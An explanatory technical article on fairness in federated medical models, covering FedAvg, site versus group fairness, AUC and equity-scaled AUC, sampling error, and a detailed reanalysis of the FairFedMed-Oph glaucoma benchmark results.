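# Accuracy Differences Between Hospitals in Federated Medical Models When Patient Demographics Differ

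## Federated training, site differences and how fairness is measured

Federated learning trains one model on data that several organisations, in medicine mostly hospitals, hold and do not share. Each hospital, or *site*, trains a copy of the model on its own records or images and sends a central server the resulting weights, the numbers that turn a patient's data into a prediction. The server averages the weights and sends the average back. Patient records stay in the hospital, which makes it easier to comply with privacy law such as the GDPR in the European Union and HIPAA in the United States. A hospital with few patients also gets a model trained on data from other hospitals' patients.

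Hospitals treat different populations. One may serve a retirement town, another a district full of students, and a third mostly one ethnic group because of its location. A shared model may then work better at some hospitals than at others, and better for some groups of patients than for others. Fixing one of these problems can leave the other unchanged. Whether joining was beneficial is a separate question, since the shared model may work less well for a group of patients than a model their own hospital could have trained alone.

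### One round of FedAvg

The standard method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind: very many devices, each with a little data and a slow connection. Hospital networks have a handful of large sites instead, but the algorithm carries over. When every site takes part, round $t$ runs like this:

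1. The server sends the current weights $w_t$ to every site.
2. Each site $k$ divides its $n_k$ training patients into small batches and works through all of them $E$ times. After each batch $b$ it nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the *loss* $\ell$, a number that grows as predictions get worse: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
3. Each site returns its finished weights, $w^k_{t+1}$.
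4. The server averages them, giving each site a weight in proportion to its number of training patients, with $n$ the total over all $K$ sites:

$$w_{t+1} = \frac{n_1 w^1_{t+1} + n_2 w^2_{t+1} + \dots + n_K w^K_{t+1}}{n}$$

If three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 training patients return values of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 for one model weight, its value for the next round is the average weighted by patient count, 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.43. The original algorithm draws only a random fraction of the sites each round, and some medical studies do the same. *FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of eye and chest images, drew two of its three eye-scan sites at a time.

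Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not always give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. When the networks started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they started from the same random weights, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either original network. FedAvg matches the second case because every site starts each round from the same weights.

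Starting from the same model limits how far the sites' models diverge, but they still diverge. With batches of 32 and one pass through the data, a hospital with 10,000 patients takes about 312 training steps on its own data before the server averages the models, and a hospital with 500 patients takes about 16. Researchers call the resulting pull towards each site's data *client drift* (a "client" is a site). If every site took a single step on all its data at once, the averaged model would exactly match one trained with the same step on a single computer holding all the records. The extra steps cause drift, which matters more when the sites are less alike. Several later methods, including SCAFFOLD, try to correct for it. Averaging can also carry a bias from one hospital's data into the model that all the others use.

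### Local-only and pooled training

The accuracy of a federated model means little without a comparison. One comparison is *local-only* training, in which a hospital trains a model on only its own patients. Another is *pooled* (or *centralised*) training, which combines every site's records in one place and trains a single model on them. Hospitals often cannot pool their records, which is why federated learning exists, but researchers who already hold all the data can train a pooled model for comparison.

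Comparing federated with pooled training shows how much accuracy is lost by keeping the records apart, mostly because of drift. Comparing federated with local-only training shows how much accuracy a hospital gains or loses by joining. The hospital with 1,000 patients has little data of its own, but all of it comes from the kind of patient it treats. If it joins, its model learns from ten times as many patients, but most of them may be quite unlike its own. Whether joining improves its accuracy depends on the disease, the model and the hospitals, and cannot be calculated in advance.

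Either comparison can use a *local test set* of held-out patients from one site, or a *shared test set* of held-out patients that is the same for every site's model.

### Whose errors the average counts

FedAvg aims to minimise the average loss over all training patients. McMahan and colleagues write this as a sum over sites,

$$f(w) = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_k(w),$$

where $F_k$ is the average loss among site $k$'s patients. Each site's patients fall into demographic groups. Let $n_{a,k}$ be the number from group $a$ at site $k$, and $F_{a,k}$ their average loss. Then

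$$F_k(w) = \sum_a \frac{n_{a,k}}{n_k}\, F_{a,k}(w).$$

Put the second line into the first and $n_k$ cancels. Collecting the terms by group leaves

$$f(w) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\, F_a(w),$$

where $n_a$ counts the patients of group $a$ at all sites together and $F_a$ is their average loss, wherever they went for treatment. The hospitals have dropped out. What remains is each group's loss, multiplied by that group's share of all the patients in the federation. For the losses on the training data this is bookkeeping and needs no assumption. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, write the corresponding sum for expected losses, on the assumption that within a group the link between inputs and outcome is the same at every site.

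If a minority group makes up 2% of patients at each of the two larger hospitals in the three-hospital example and 90% at the smallest, it accounts for 120 + 60 + 900 = 1,080 of the 10,000 patients, a weight of 10.8%. A change to the model that lowers everyone else's loss by 0.01 and raises the minority's loss by 0.08 would slightly improve the objective, since 0.892 × 0.01 is slightly more than 0.108 × 0.08. It would also raise the average loss at the smallest hospital by about 0.07. FedAvg would accept this change. Pooling the records would not help the minority group here, because pooled training minimises the same sum. Training only on the smallest hospital's data would give the group a weight of 90%, but the model would have only 1,000 patients to learn from.

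A small weight harms a group when it needs different predictions from the same data, but not when one model can suit everybody. Papadaki and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which a positive reading on the only available measurement means a 60% chance of the outcome in one group and a 90% chance in the other. A model that cannot tell the groups apart has to predict the same probability for both. If the groups are equal in size, predicting 75% minimises the average loss for the usual loss functions. If the first group makes up a tenth of the patients, that prediction rises to 87%, which is 3 points too low for the majority and 27 points too high for the minority.

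Low accuracy at a hospital comes more from its patients' demographic group being small across the federation than from the hospital being small. For example, a model can be very accurate at a small hospital with mostly older patients if the large hospitals in the federation also treat mostly older patients.

### Fair to hospitals or fair to patients

The literature has two main notions of fairness. *Site fairness*, also called client or performance fairness, means that a model performs similarly at every participating hospital (a small *site gap*). *Group fairness* means that it performs similarly for different demographic groups, such as women and men or Asian, Black and White patients, regardless of hospital (a small *group gap*). Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* that a gain in fairness across the whole federation may not carry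 over to the patients at each hospital.

Papadaki and colleagues worked out exactly when fairness across sites and fairness across patient groups agree. Some methods protect the worst-off site by giving it more weight in training. This also raises the weight of the groups treated there, in proportion to their share of the site's patients. Site weights can therefore produce only group weights that match some blend of the sites' patient mixes. If one hospital's patients are split 60/40 between two groups and another's are split 40/60, no choice of site weights can raise either group's weight above 60%. If a group needs a weight of 80% to be served as well as the other, protecting the worst-off site cannot provide it. When each hospital treats a single group, protecting sites is equivalent to protecting groups.

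Their experiments support this. They simulated 40 sites and compared FedAvg, a method that minimises the loss of the worst-off site, and their own method, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group. The site-based method matched the group-based one only when each site held one group. Under FedAvg, accuracy for the best-served group stayed about the same across the set-ups, while accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the sites' mixes of groups became more different. The data were income and employment records and pictures of clothes and everyday objects, and for the pictures the "groups" were the categories to recognise. The experiments are good evidence for the mechanism but, because none of the data were medical, weak evidence for how large the effect is in a hospital.

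That weakness is common. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 121 papers on the subject, fewer than 10% of which evaluated their methods on data from the field that motivated them. Most split a standard dataset into artificial sites. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (Mir, Abbas and Lee, 2026) reviews 38 healthcare studies published between 2020 and 2024, of which 19 dealt with fairness between sites and 22 with fairness between patient groups. Only four looked at combinations of characteristics, such as older women from a minority, and five reported use in real clinical settings. The review included only studies that explicitly discussed ethics, so these shares are probably lower in federated healthcare research as a whole.

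### Why a model does worse at one hospital

A model's accuracy can differ between hospitals for three reasons, which call for different responses. The hospitals may have different patient mixes, the relationship between the image or record and the disease may differ between patient groups, or the hospitals may have different equipment or practices.

A difference in patient mix can by itself create an accuracy gap between hospitals. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients under 60 and 80% of patients aged 60 or over at every hospital. At a hospital where 80% of patients are under 60, its accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88%. At one where 20% of patients are under 60, it is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 80 = 82%. The hospitals differ by six points even though the model is equally accurate for a 70-year-old at both. This gap equals the difference in the share of patients under 60 (60 percentage points)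 times the difference in accuracy between the age groups (10 percentage points), so it would disappear if either difference were zero.

A simple check is therefore to measure accuracy for each group at each site and then apply the same demographic mix to all sites. If the second hospital's accuracy had been 78%, four of the ten points between the hospitals would have needed another explanation.

A model may be less accurate for older patients because it was trained on too few of them. But *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally when groups differ in their health. Suppose a model knows every patient's true risk and calls everyone below 50% healthy. That call is right 95% of the time for a patient with a 5% risk, 85% of the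 time for one with a 15% risk, and 75% of the time for one with a 25% risk. If half the younger patients have a 5% risk and half a 15% risk, the model is 90% accurate for them. If half the older patients have a 15% risk and half a 25% risk, it is 80% accurate for them. No model could do better from those records, and patients with a 15% risk get the same accuracy at any age. Pfohl and colleagues call this *covariate shift*, meaning that the records differ between groups while the link from record to outcome stays the same. They recommend weighting patients to make the groups comparable before interpreting a gap as a defect of the model. More training on the same records would not close the ten-point gap in this example, but the gap may still deserve attention, since a better diagnostic test might help older patients.

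When the same record means different things in different groups, however, a single shared model that lacks group information ends up with a compromise, like the 87% above. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish *outcome shift*, where patients with identical records have different chances of the outcome depending on their group, from *presentation shift*, where the same disease shows itself differently. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), an analysis of bias in medical images, gives biological differences between groups as one source of such shifts and accepts that a model should sometimes use group information. One remedy is to tell the model which group the patient belongs to. Another is *personalised federated training*, which gives each site its own adapted version of the model, but this can help only to the extent that the groups are concentrated at different sites.

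A disease may also be more common in one group while looking the same in both, which Pfohl and colleagues call *label shift*. A model that does not use group membership will detect the same share of sick patients in each group and wrongly flag the same share of healthy patients, but its accuracy will differ because the groups contain different proportions of sick people.

When hospitals differ in equipment and practice, the gap comes from the hospital itself, and the same patient would have had a different image or recorded diagnosis at another hospital. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes locations that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so one location's images show it earlier than another's. It also describes labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports, with more mistakes in some languages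 than in others. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) distinguishes differences in who the patients are or how common the disease is, which leave the link from image to disease label intact, from differences in labelling, which change it. Labelling differences also make the test unreliable, since a hospital that tests against wrong labels will measure the wrong accuracy.

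The harm from wrong labels depends on how easily a model can identify the patient group from the image. Jones and Glocker took eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient characteristic, and relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy to imitate underdiagnosis. They then tested on correct labels. Where the group was easy to identify, as sex is from a chest X-ray, the underdiagnosed group generally lost accuracy and the other group was mostly unharmed. Where it was hard to identify, as sex is from a retinal photograph, they found no significant loss for either group, because the correct labels of one made up for the wrong labels of the other. They did not use federated training. If the result carries over, a hospital that underdiagnoses one sex would harm that group more in a federation for chest X-rays than in one for retinal photographs.

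Real hospital data usually contain all three causes at once, and patient selection complicates them further. A specialist centre, for example, sees people whom other doctors found worrying. According to Pfohl and colleagues, the best model for such a selected population still holds for the wider one if selection depended only on what is in the record or only on the group, but it can fail if selection also depended on the outcome. Researchers who create artificial sites by splitting one hospital's patients avoid much of this problem, but because all their data come from one hospital, they learn nothing about differences in equipment.

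### Why AUC behaves differently

Most medical studies report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, alongside accuracy or instead of it. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, interpret it as the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

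Accuracy is an average over patients, so a site's accuracy always lies between those of its groups. AUC is an average over pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, who may come from different groups, so a site's AUC can be lower than that of any of its groups. For example, a site might have two groups, each with one sick and one healthy patient. In group A the sick patient scores 0.9 and the healthy one 0.6. In group B the scores are 0.5 and 0.2. The sick patient scores higher within each group, so each group's AUC is 1. Pooling the groups gives four pairs, and one is in the wrong order because the sick patient from B (0.5) scores below the healthy patient from A (0.6), so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

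So a hospital that treats only group A will report a perfect AUC on its local test set, and so will a hospital that treats only group B, with the same model. On a shared test set the figure is 0.75. Neither is wrong. The local figure answers whether the model can rank the patients of that hospital, and the shared figure whether it can rank patients across the whole federation. In general

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{a,b} p_a\, q_b\, \text{AUC}_{ab},$$

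where $p_a$ is group $a$'s share of the sick patients, $q_b$ is group $b$'s share of the healthy ones, and $\text{AUC}_{ab}$ is the probability that a sick patient from $a$ scores above a healthy patient from $b$. Give the two groups the scores above, and let a hospital have a share $p$ of its sick and of its healthy patients from group A. Its AUC works out as $1 - p(1-p)$. A hospital with 80% from group A and a hospital with 20% both get 0.84, and a hospital with an even split gets the lowest value, 0.75. Accuracy in the age example differed between opposite mixes. Here AUC cannot tell them apart, and it marks down the most diverse hospital.

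Pooling patients can also make the AUC higher than it is within each group. Suppose two groups are the same size, with 80% of patients sick in one and 20% in the other. A model that recognises only a patient's group gives everyone in the first group a score of 0.8 and everyone in the second 0.2. Its AUC is 0.5 within each group, because all the scores tie, but 0.80 on the pooled patients. A model can therefore have a respectable AUC on a shared test set even if it can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones within any group.

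Salazar and colleagues describe two ways to check fairness in a federation when nobody can see all the data. Each site can compute its own figures for the server to combine, or the sites can contribute patients to a common validation set. The first method loses no information about accuracy, because counts of right and wrong answers add up across sites. It does lose information about AUC, because no site compares its sick patients with another site's healthy ones. For example, the average of the two perfect local AUCs above is 1, whatever the pooled AUC is.

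### Measures of the group gap

The simplest measure is the *group gap in AUC*, the difference between the highest and lowest AUCs computed separately within each group. It ignores pairs of patients from different groups.

Several medical papers, Li and colleagues' among them, also report an *equity-scaled AUC*, or ES-AUC, which rolls overall performance and the gaps between groups into one number:

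$$\text{ES-AUC} = \frac{\text{AUC}}{1 + \sum_a \lvert \text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_a \rvert}$$

One of their FedAvg results on eye images has an overall AUC of 0.746, and group AUCs of 0.815 for Asian, 0.786 for Black and 0.719 for White patients. The group AUCs differ from the overall AUC by 0.069, 0.040 and 0.027, which sum to 0.136, so the ES-AUC is 0.746 divided by 1.136, or 0.657. The sum grows with the number of groups, so an ES-AUC for three racial groups is not comparable with one for two sexes. A group that does better than average also lowers the score, just as a group that does worse does. For example, if the overall AUC is 0.75 and the group AUCs are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.70, the ES-AUC is 0.65. If the model then gets worse for the first group, so that its AUC falls to 0.75 and the overall AUC to 0.735, the ES-AUC rises to 0.69 even though no patient is better off. Jones and Glocker mention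 this "levelling down" as a known failing of methods that aim for equality between groups, and it is a reason to look at each group's AUC before the ES-AUC.

The remaining measures need a cut-off score above which the model flags a patient as sick. Write $s_a$ for the share of group $a$ that the model flags, $t_a$ for the share of its sick patients that the model flags (the true positive rate, or sensitivity), and $f_a$ for the share of its healthy patients that the model flags (the false positive rate). For two groups A and B:

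- **Demographic parity difference** is $\lvert s_A - s_B \rvert$. Some papers call it statistical parity difference.
- **Equal opportunity difference** is $\lvert t_A - t_B \rvert$.
- **Equalised odds difference** is the larger of $\lvert t_A - t_B \rvert$ and $\lvert f_A - f_B \rvert$. Some authors average the two instead.

Zero is the best value for each measure. With more than two groups, researchers usually take the difference between the highest and lowest rates, though Li and colleagues warn that these measures were designed for two groups and become less informative with more.

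Papers use "EOD" for both equal opportunity difference and equalised odds difference. Li and colleagues, for instance, use it for equal opportunity difference. The two measures can differ by the maximum possible amount. With a cut-off of 0.4 for the four patients from before, the model flags both sick patients, so the equal opportunity difference is 0. It also flags the healthy patient in group A but not the one in group B, so the equalised odds difference is 1. It is best to write out both names to avoid confusion.

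AUC reveals little about a model's decisions, as the same four patients show. When the cut-off moves to 0.55, the model flags everyone in group A and nobody in group B. All three differences are then 1, while the group gap in AUC is still 0.

Of the three measures, only demographic parity difference ignores who is actually sick, which is a problem in medicine. If a disease affects 30% of older and 10% of younger patients, a model that is always right has a demographic parity difference of 0.2. A model could reach zero only by missing sick older patients or flagging healthy younger ones. The other two measures are zero for a perfect model, but Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible imperfect model usually has unequal true and false positive rates, for the same reason that it has unequal accuracy. A value above zero is a reason to look for the cause, but it does not prove that the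 model was trained badly.

### How much of a gap is chance

All these figures come from a limited number of test patients, and the smallest groups have the fewest. Hanley and McNeil gave a formula for the standard error of an AUC, the typical distance between the measured value and the one that an unlimited supply of patients would give. With a true AUC of $\theta$, $n_S$ sick patients and $n_H$ healthy ones,

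$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_S - 1)(Q_1 - \theta^2) + (n_H - 1)(Q_2 - \theta^2)}{n_S\, n_H}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random sick patients both score above one random healthy patient, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random sick patient scores above two random healthy ones. The usual approximations are $Q_1 = \theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2 = 2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$.

For a group with 9 sick and 9 healthy test patients and an AUC of 0.8, $Q_1$ is 0.667, $Q_2$ is 0.711 and $\theta^2$ is 0.64. The numerator is 0.16 + 8 × 0.027 + 8 × 0.071, or about 0.94. Dividing by 81 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.11. The usual 95% range, two standard errors either way, runs from about 0.6, a poor model, to the maximum of 1, a perfect one. Groups this small do occur when researchers divide a minority's test patients among several sites.

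The gap in AUC between two groups is even less certain than either group's AUC, because both AUCs are estimates. If each group has 9 sick and 9 healthy patients, the standard error of the gap is about 0.15, so even a gap of 0.25 could easily be due to chance. With 100 sick and 100 healthy patients in each group, the standard error falls to 0.03 for each AUC and 0.04 for the gap. The number of sick patients often limits precision. An AUC from 20 sick and 180 healthy patients has a standard error of 0.06, twice that from 100 of each.

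Comparing a federated model with a local-only one is easier, provided both are tested on the same patients, because patients who are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other and much of the chance variation cancels. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many patients such a paired comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, starting from an AUC of 0.80. Detecting a difference of 0.10 requires between 36 and 142 sick patients and as many healthy ones, depending on the type of score and how closely the two tests agree. Detecting a difference of 0.02 requires between 909 and 3,709 of each. Many differences between federated methods are about 0.02.

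Machine-learning papers often print a "±" after each result, but it usually doesn't measure the error that comes from testing on a small number of patients. Papadaki and colleagues, for example, report the standard deviation over three training runs, which measures how much the result varies with randomness in training when the test patients stay the same. With 18 test patients, an AUC can be nearly identical in every run and still be 0.1 away from the true value.

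## Glaucoma detection at three simulated sites

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, usually without symptoms until some sight is lost, and doctors look for it in images of the back of the eye. Li and colleagues use glaucoma detection as the task in FairFedMed-Oph, the eye-image part of their benchmark. The dataset covers 16,681 patients of one eye hospital in Boston. It includes fundus images, which are flat pictures of the retina taken here with a scanning laser, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are stacks of 128 cross-sections through the retina. It also records each patient's race, gender, ethnicity and preferred language.

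### Dividing one hospital into three

Li and colleagues divided patients from one hospital into three simulated sites, giving each site a different mix of gender, race, language and ethnicity. The sites therefore differ mainly in patient demographics and little in equipment or labelling.

Li and colleagues seem to have divided the patients into sites separately for each characteristic, so "site 2" in one experiment is probably not the same set of patients as "site 2" in another. FedAvg does not use race or language, so if the sites were fixed, its overall AUC at site 2 should be about the same in every experiment. On fundus images, however, it is 74.6 in the experiment on race, 75.8 for language, 78.9 for ethnicity and 74.2 for gender (AUCs here and below are multiplied by 100, as in their paper).

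Spanish speakers make up only 1.6% of the patients, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset mainly reflects an affluent urban area, with few Asian, Hispanic and non-English-speaking patients. In a related Harvard glaucoma collection of 10,000 samples, the largest ethnic group makes up 95.8% of the samples and the largest language group 97.3%, while race and gender are relatively balanced, according to *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025).

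About 11,700 of the FairFedMed-Oph patients (70%) are for training, 1,700 (10%) are for validation, which means choosing settings, and 3,300 (20%) are for testing. If the sites are equal in size, each has about 3,900 training patients and 1,100 test patients.

Training runs for 50 passes through the data in batches of 32. In each round the server picks two of the three sites at random and blends their result into a running average of earlier rounds, so the model changes less abruptly when a site is left out. For OCT, the model receives eight of the 128 cross-sections. Li and colleagues also tested their own method with all three sites in every round, using OCT scans and ethnicity as the characteristic. The overall AUC was 82.7 with three sites and 82.4 with two, and the AUC for Hispanic patients was 86.2 with three and 84.2 with two. The results for Hispanic patients varied by 2 points or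 more between repeated runs, so leaving one site out of each round did no clear harm.

### How FairLoRA works

Li and colleagues compared six methods, two of which, FedAvg and FedHEAL, retrain the whole network. FedHEAL is a variant meant for sites whose data differ. It restricts each site's updates to the weights that matter most for that site's data.

The other four start from CLIP, a network trained on everyday images and their captions, and keep its weights frozen. CLIP turns an image and a piece of text into lists of numbers and measures how well the two match, so a model can diagnose an eye by comparing its image with the word "glaucoma". PromptFL trains only the numbers that represent the text. FedOTP trains a shared text prompt and a local one for each site. ViTAdapter inserts small trainable modules into the image network. FairLoRA, Li and colleagues' own method, also changes the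 image network, but the change depends on the patient's group.

It builds on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a large weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a small correction to add to it. In FairLoRA the correction for a patient is

$$\Delta W = U S V, \qquad S = \sum_g \pi_g S_g.$$

In ViT-B/16, the larger of the two image networks that Li and colleagues used, a typical weight matrix is 768 by 768, or about 590,000 numbers. FairLoRA changes this matrix using 12 patterns, each made from one column of $U$ and one row of $V$, so $U$ and $V$ together hold 18,432 numbers. The diagonal of $S$ holds 12 *singular values*, which set how strongly each pattern applies.

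All groups share $U$ and $V$, and each group $g$ has its own singular values $S_g$. The number $\pi_g$ is 1 for the patient's own group and 0 for the others, so a training image from a Black patient updates $U$, $V$ and the singular values for Black patients, but not those for Asian or White patients. The server then averages $U$, $V$ and each group's singular values over the sites. A site with few Asian patients thus receives singular values for Asian patients that other sites helped to train. In each weight matrix, the networks for two racial groups differ in only 12 numbers.

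$U$ starts at zero, so training begins from unmodified CLIP. The singular values start between 0.5 and 0.1. Half start the same for every group, and the other half are ordered differently for each group, so each group starts with a different strongest pattern. When Li and colleagues started all groups with identical values, the AUC on fundus images reached 79.5 early in training and then fell to 77.5. When half the values were reordered for each group, it stayed at about 79.

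The method requires the patient's group as input and handles only one characteristic at a time. If a patient's record gives no race, the method blends the groups' singular values, with each weight $\pi_g$ set to that group's share of the dataset. For example, if a dataset is 10% Asian, 15% Black and 75% White, and one pattern has singular values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three groups, the blended value is 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.075 = 0.17.

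Li and colleagues tested this on OCT scans by withholding every patient's race. The overall AUC fell from 83.3 to 82.8. The AUC fell from 84.4 to 83.7 for Asian patients and from 78.9 to 78.7 for Black patients, and rose from 83.2 to 83.3 for White patients. This is reassuring for hospitals with incomplete records, but it also means the group-specific values add very little at diagnosis. Most of FairLoRA's lead over other methods must come from something else, and another of their experiments suggests that the source is ordinary LoRA, which makes no distinction between groups. Adding it to PromptFL raised the overall AUC on fundus images by 3 points and the ES-AUC, which is the overall AUC reduced to account for gaps between groups, by 6.

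### Results by race

The table gives the ViT-B/16 results for race at sites 2 and 3, with group AUCs in the order Asian / Black / White.

| Method | Site | Fundus: overall | Fundus: ES-AUC | Fundus: groups | OCT: overall | OCT: ES-AUC | OCT: groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 2 | 74.6 | 65.7 | 81.5 / 78.6 / 71.9 | 75.3 | 66.6 | 83.0 / 71.5 / 73.8 |
| FedAvg | 3 | 74.2 | 68.5 | 78.7 / 73.3 / 71.2 | 77.6 | 69.4 | 81.2 / 72.6 / 74.4 |
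| FedHEAL | 2 | 75.1 | 66.3 | 80.3 / 79.6 / 71.5 | 74.0 | 71.8 | 75.3 / 72.2 / 74.1 |
| FedHEAL | 3 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 79.8 / 76.3 / 68.2 | 76.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 / 80.0 / 76.5 |
| PromptFL | 2 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 76.3 / 70.1 / 73.1 | 78.3 | 68.9 | 86.5 / 73.0 / 78.3 |
| PromptFL | 3 | 74.7 | 71.3 | 72.5 / 73.2 / 75.0 | 78.1 | 70.4 | 84.2 / 73.4 / 78.3 |
| FedOTP | 2 | 72.7 | about 69 | 76.4 / 71.0 / 72.8 | 77.6 | 69.4 | 84.3 / 72.5 / 77.7 |
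| FedOTP | 3 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 70.5 / 74.3 / 75.8 | 76.5 | 67.3 | 82.6 / 69.4 / 77.1 |
| ViTAdapter | 2 | 75.5 | 67.7 | 81.3 / 70.8 / 77.1 | 75.6 | 68.7 | 77.5 / 71.0 / 75.9 |
| ViTAdapter | 3 | 74.5 | 66.7 | 76.8 / 68.2 / 75.3 | 74.5 | 67.3 | 76.5 / 63.4 / 73.9 |
| FairLoRA | 2 | 80.2 | 73.0 | 80.5 / 72.7 / 81.2 | 82.8 | 72.9 | 91.3 / 78.3 / 82.2 |
| FairLoRA | 3 | 78.7 | 70.9 | 81.9 / 71.0 / 78.8 | 83.4 | 76.1 | 88.3 / 78.8 / 83.2 |

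The first row is the earlier worked example of ES-AUC. The two sites differ little in overall AUC, by 0.4 points for FedAvg on fundus images, while the gap between Asian and White patients at site 2 is 9.6 points. The sites share a hospital, and their different racial mixes did not make the model noticeably worse at either one. A federation that compared only overall AUC between sites would have missed the gap between racial groups.

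FairLoRA has the highest overall AUC in all four comparisons. On OCT scans it improves on FedAvg for every group, including by 6 to 7 points for Black patients. On fundus images, the AUC for Black patients falls from 78.6 under FedAvg to 72.7 under FairLoRA at site 2, and from 73.3 to 71.0 at site 3, while White patients gain 9.3 and 7.6 points. The ES-AUC still rises at both sites. At site 2, White patients, who had the lowest AUC under FedAvg, move above the overall AUC, and the sum of the groups' distances from it shrinks from 13.6 to 8.8 points. At site 3 that sum grows from 8.4 to 11.0 points, and the ES-AUC rises only because the overall AUC does. A hospital that chose FairLoRA for its ES-AUC would therefore get a model with a lower AUC for its Black patients than FedAvg.

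Which group gets the worst results also depends on the method. On fundus images, White patients get the worst results from the two fully retrained networks, and Black or Asian patients get the worst results from the four methods built on CLIP. The gender gap also reverses at site 3, where FedAvg has an AUC of 78.6 for men and about 73 for women, while FairLoRA has 74.0 for men and 82.2 for women. All the methods train on the same patients, so the patient mix cannot be the only reason a group does badly. The starting network and how much of it the sites retrain also matter.

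FairLoRA does worse than other methods on measures that depend on a cut-off. Its equal opportunity difference between racial groups on fundus images is 19.8 points at site 2 and 28.0 at site 3, compared with 15.0 and 9.7 for PromptFL. So at site 3 FairLoRA flags 28 more of every 100 people with glaucoma in one racial group than in another, almost three times PromptFL's difference. Li and colleagues describe FairLoRA's values as slightly higher than those of the prompt-based methods, which understates the difference at site 3.

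*FairEnc* (2026) reports the same conflict outside federated learning. In a test on colour fundus photographs, its glaucoma model had the smallest gaps between genders and between age groups on cut-off measures, but its diagnostic performance was only competitive with that of other models. The paper attributes this to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

Some of the cut-off measures for FedAvg and FedHEAL look like copying errors. FedAvg's equal opportunity differences for race at the two sites are 23.5 and 19.4 on both fundus images and OCT scans. FedHEAL's equal opportunity differences for race on fundus images are 21.4 and 22.8, and its demographic parity differences are 19.6 and 17.3. All four numbers reappear as FedAvg's figures for language on OCT scans. Separate experiments would hardly ever agree this closely, so it is safer not to compare these two methods with the others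 on the cut-off measures. The AUCs do not have this problem. Putting the group AUCs into the ES-AUC formula gives the printed ES-AUC in most rows, and the differences elsewhere are small enough to come from averaging over runs.

### What "Avg." means

Each method also has a row marked "Avg.", which Li and colleagues describe as the performance of the global model. Its figures appear to be plain means of the three sites' results, rather than results from testing the shared model on all test patients together. In the language experiment on fundus images, FedAvg's overall AUCs are 76.2, 75.8 and 73.2, and their mean is 75.1, the figure in the "Avg." row. PromptFL's AUCs for Spanish speakers are 66.7, 77.2 and 83.3, and their mean of 75.7 also matches. The "±" values are averaged too, so 5.4, 0.4 and 0.0 become 1.9.

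FairFedMed-Oph has only local test results, which are not enough to determine whether one cut-off would suit the whole federation. The mean across the three sites also weights each site equally, even if a site has few patients from a given group.

The averages hide large differences between sites. FairLoRA's mean AUC for Asian patients on OCT scans is 84.4. The AUC is 91.3 at site 2 and 88.3 at site 3, so it must be about 74 at site 1. The same subtraction gives 84 for White patients and 80 for Black patients at site 1. Asian patients have the lowest AUC of any racial group at site 1 and the highest at the other two sites. Chance alone could produce a difference of this size if each site has fewer than about 50 Asian test patients. With many more, the low AUC for Asian patients at site 1 would need another explanation.

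In the ethnicity experiment on fundus images, FedAvg has a large site gap, with an overall AUC of 78.9 at site 2 and 71.7 at site 3. The AUC for non-Hispanic patients is also lower at site 3 (73.1, compared with 78.2 at site 2), so the share of Hispanic patients does not explain the gap. Patients at site 3 do not seem harder to diagnose in general, since PromptFL and FedOTP do about equally well at both sites. FedHEAL, which retrains the full network as FedAvg does, has a gap of 4.4 points. Full retraining may have fitted the averaged model to the other two sites at the expense of site 3, though on OCT scans FedAvg does better at site 3 than at site 2.

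### The smallest groups

Spanish speakers are 1.6% of the 16,681 patients, or about 267 people. About 53 of them, a fifth, are test patients, or about 18 per site if spread evenly. An AUC of 80 from 18 patients has a standard error of about 11 points, as worked out earlier. The "±" values in the published tables are often much smaller because they reflect only the variation between repeated training runs.

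Spanish speakers were probably not spread evenly, and site 3 may have far fewer than 18. In the language experiment on OCT scans, PromptFL, FedOTP and FairLoRA all have an AUC of exactly 87.5 for Spanish speakers at site 3, with a spread of 0.0. On fundus images, PromptFL has 83.3 there, also with a spread of 0.0. These AUCs match 7/8 and 5/6, which a model would get by correctly ranking 21 and 20 of the 24 sick-healthy pairs formed by three sick and eight healthy patients. The exact count is a guess, and some other methods' results do not fit 24 pairs, but three different methods would be unlikely to get the same AUC in every run on a large group. With three sick and eight healthy patients, the standard error would be about 17 points.

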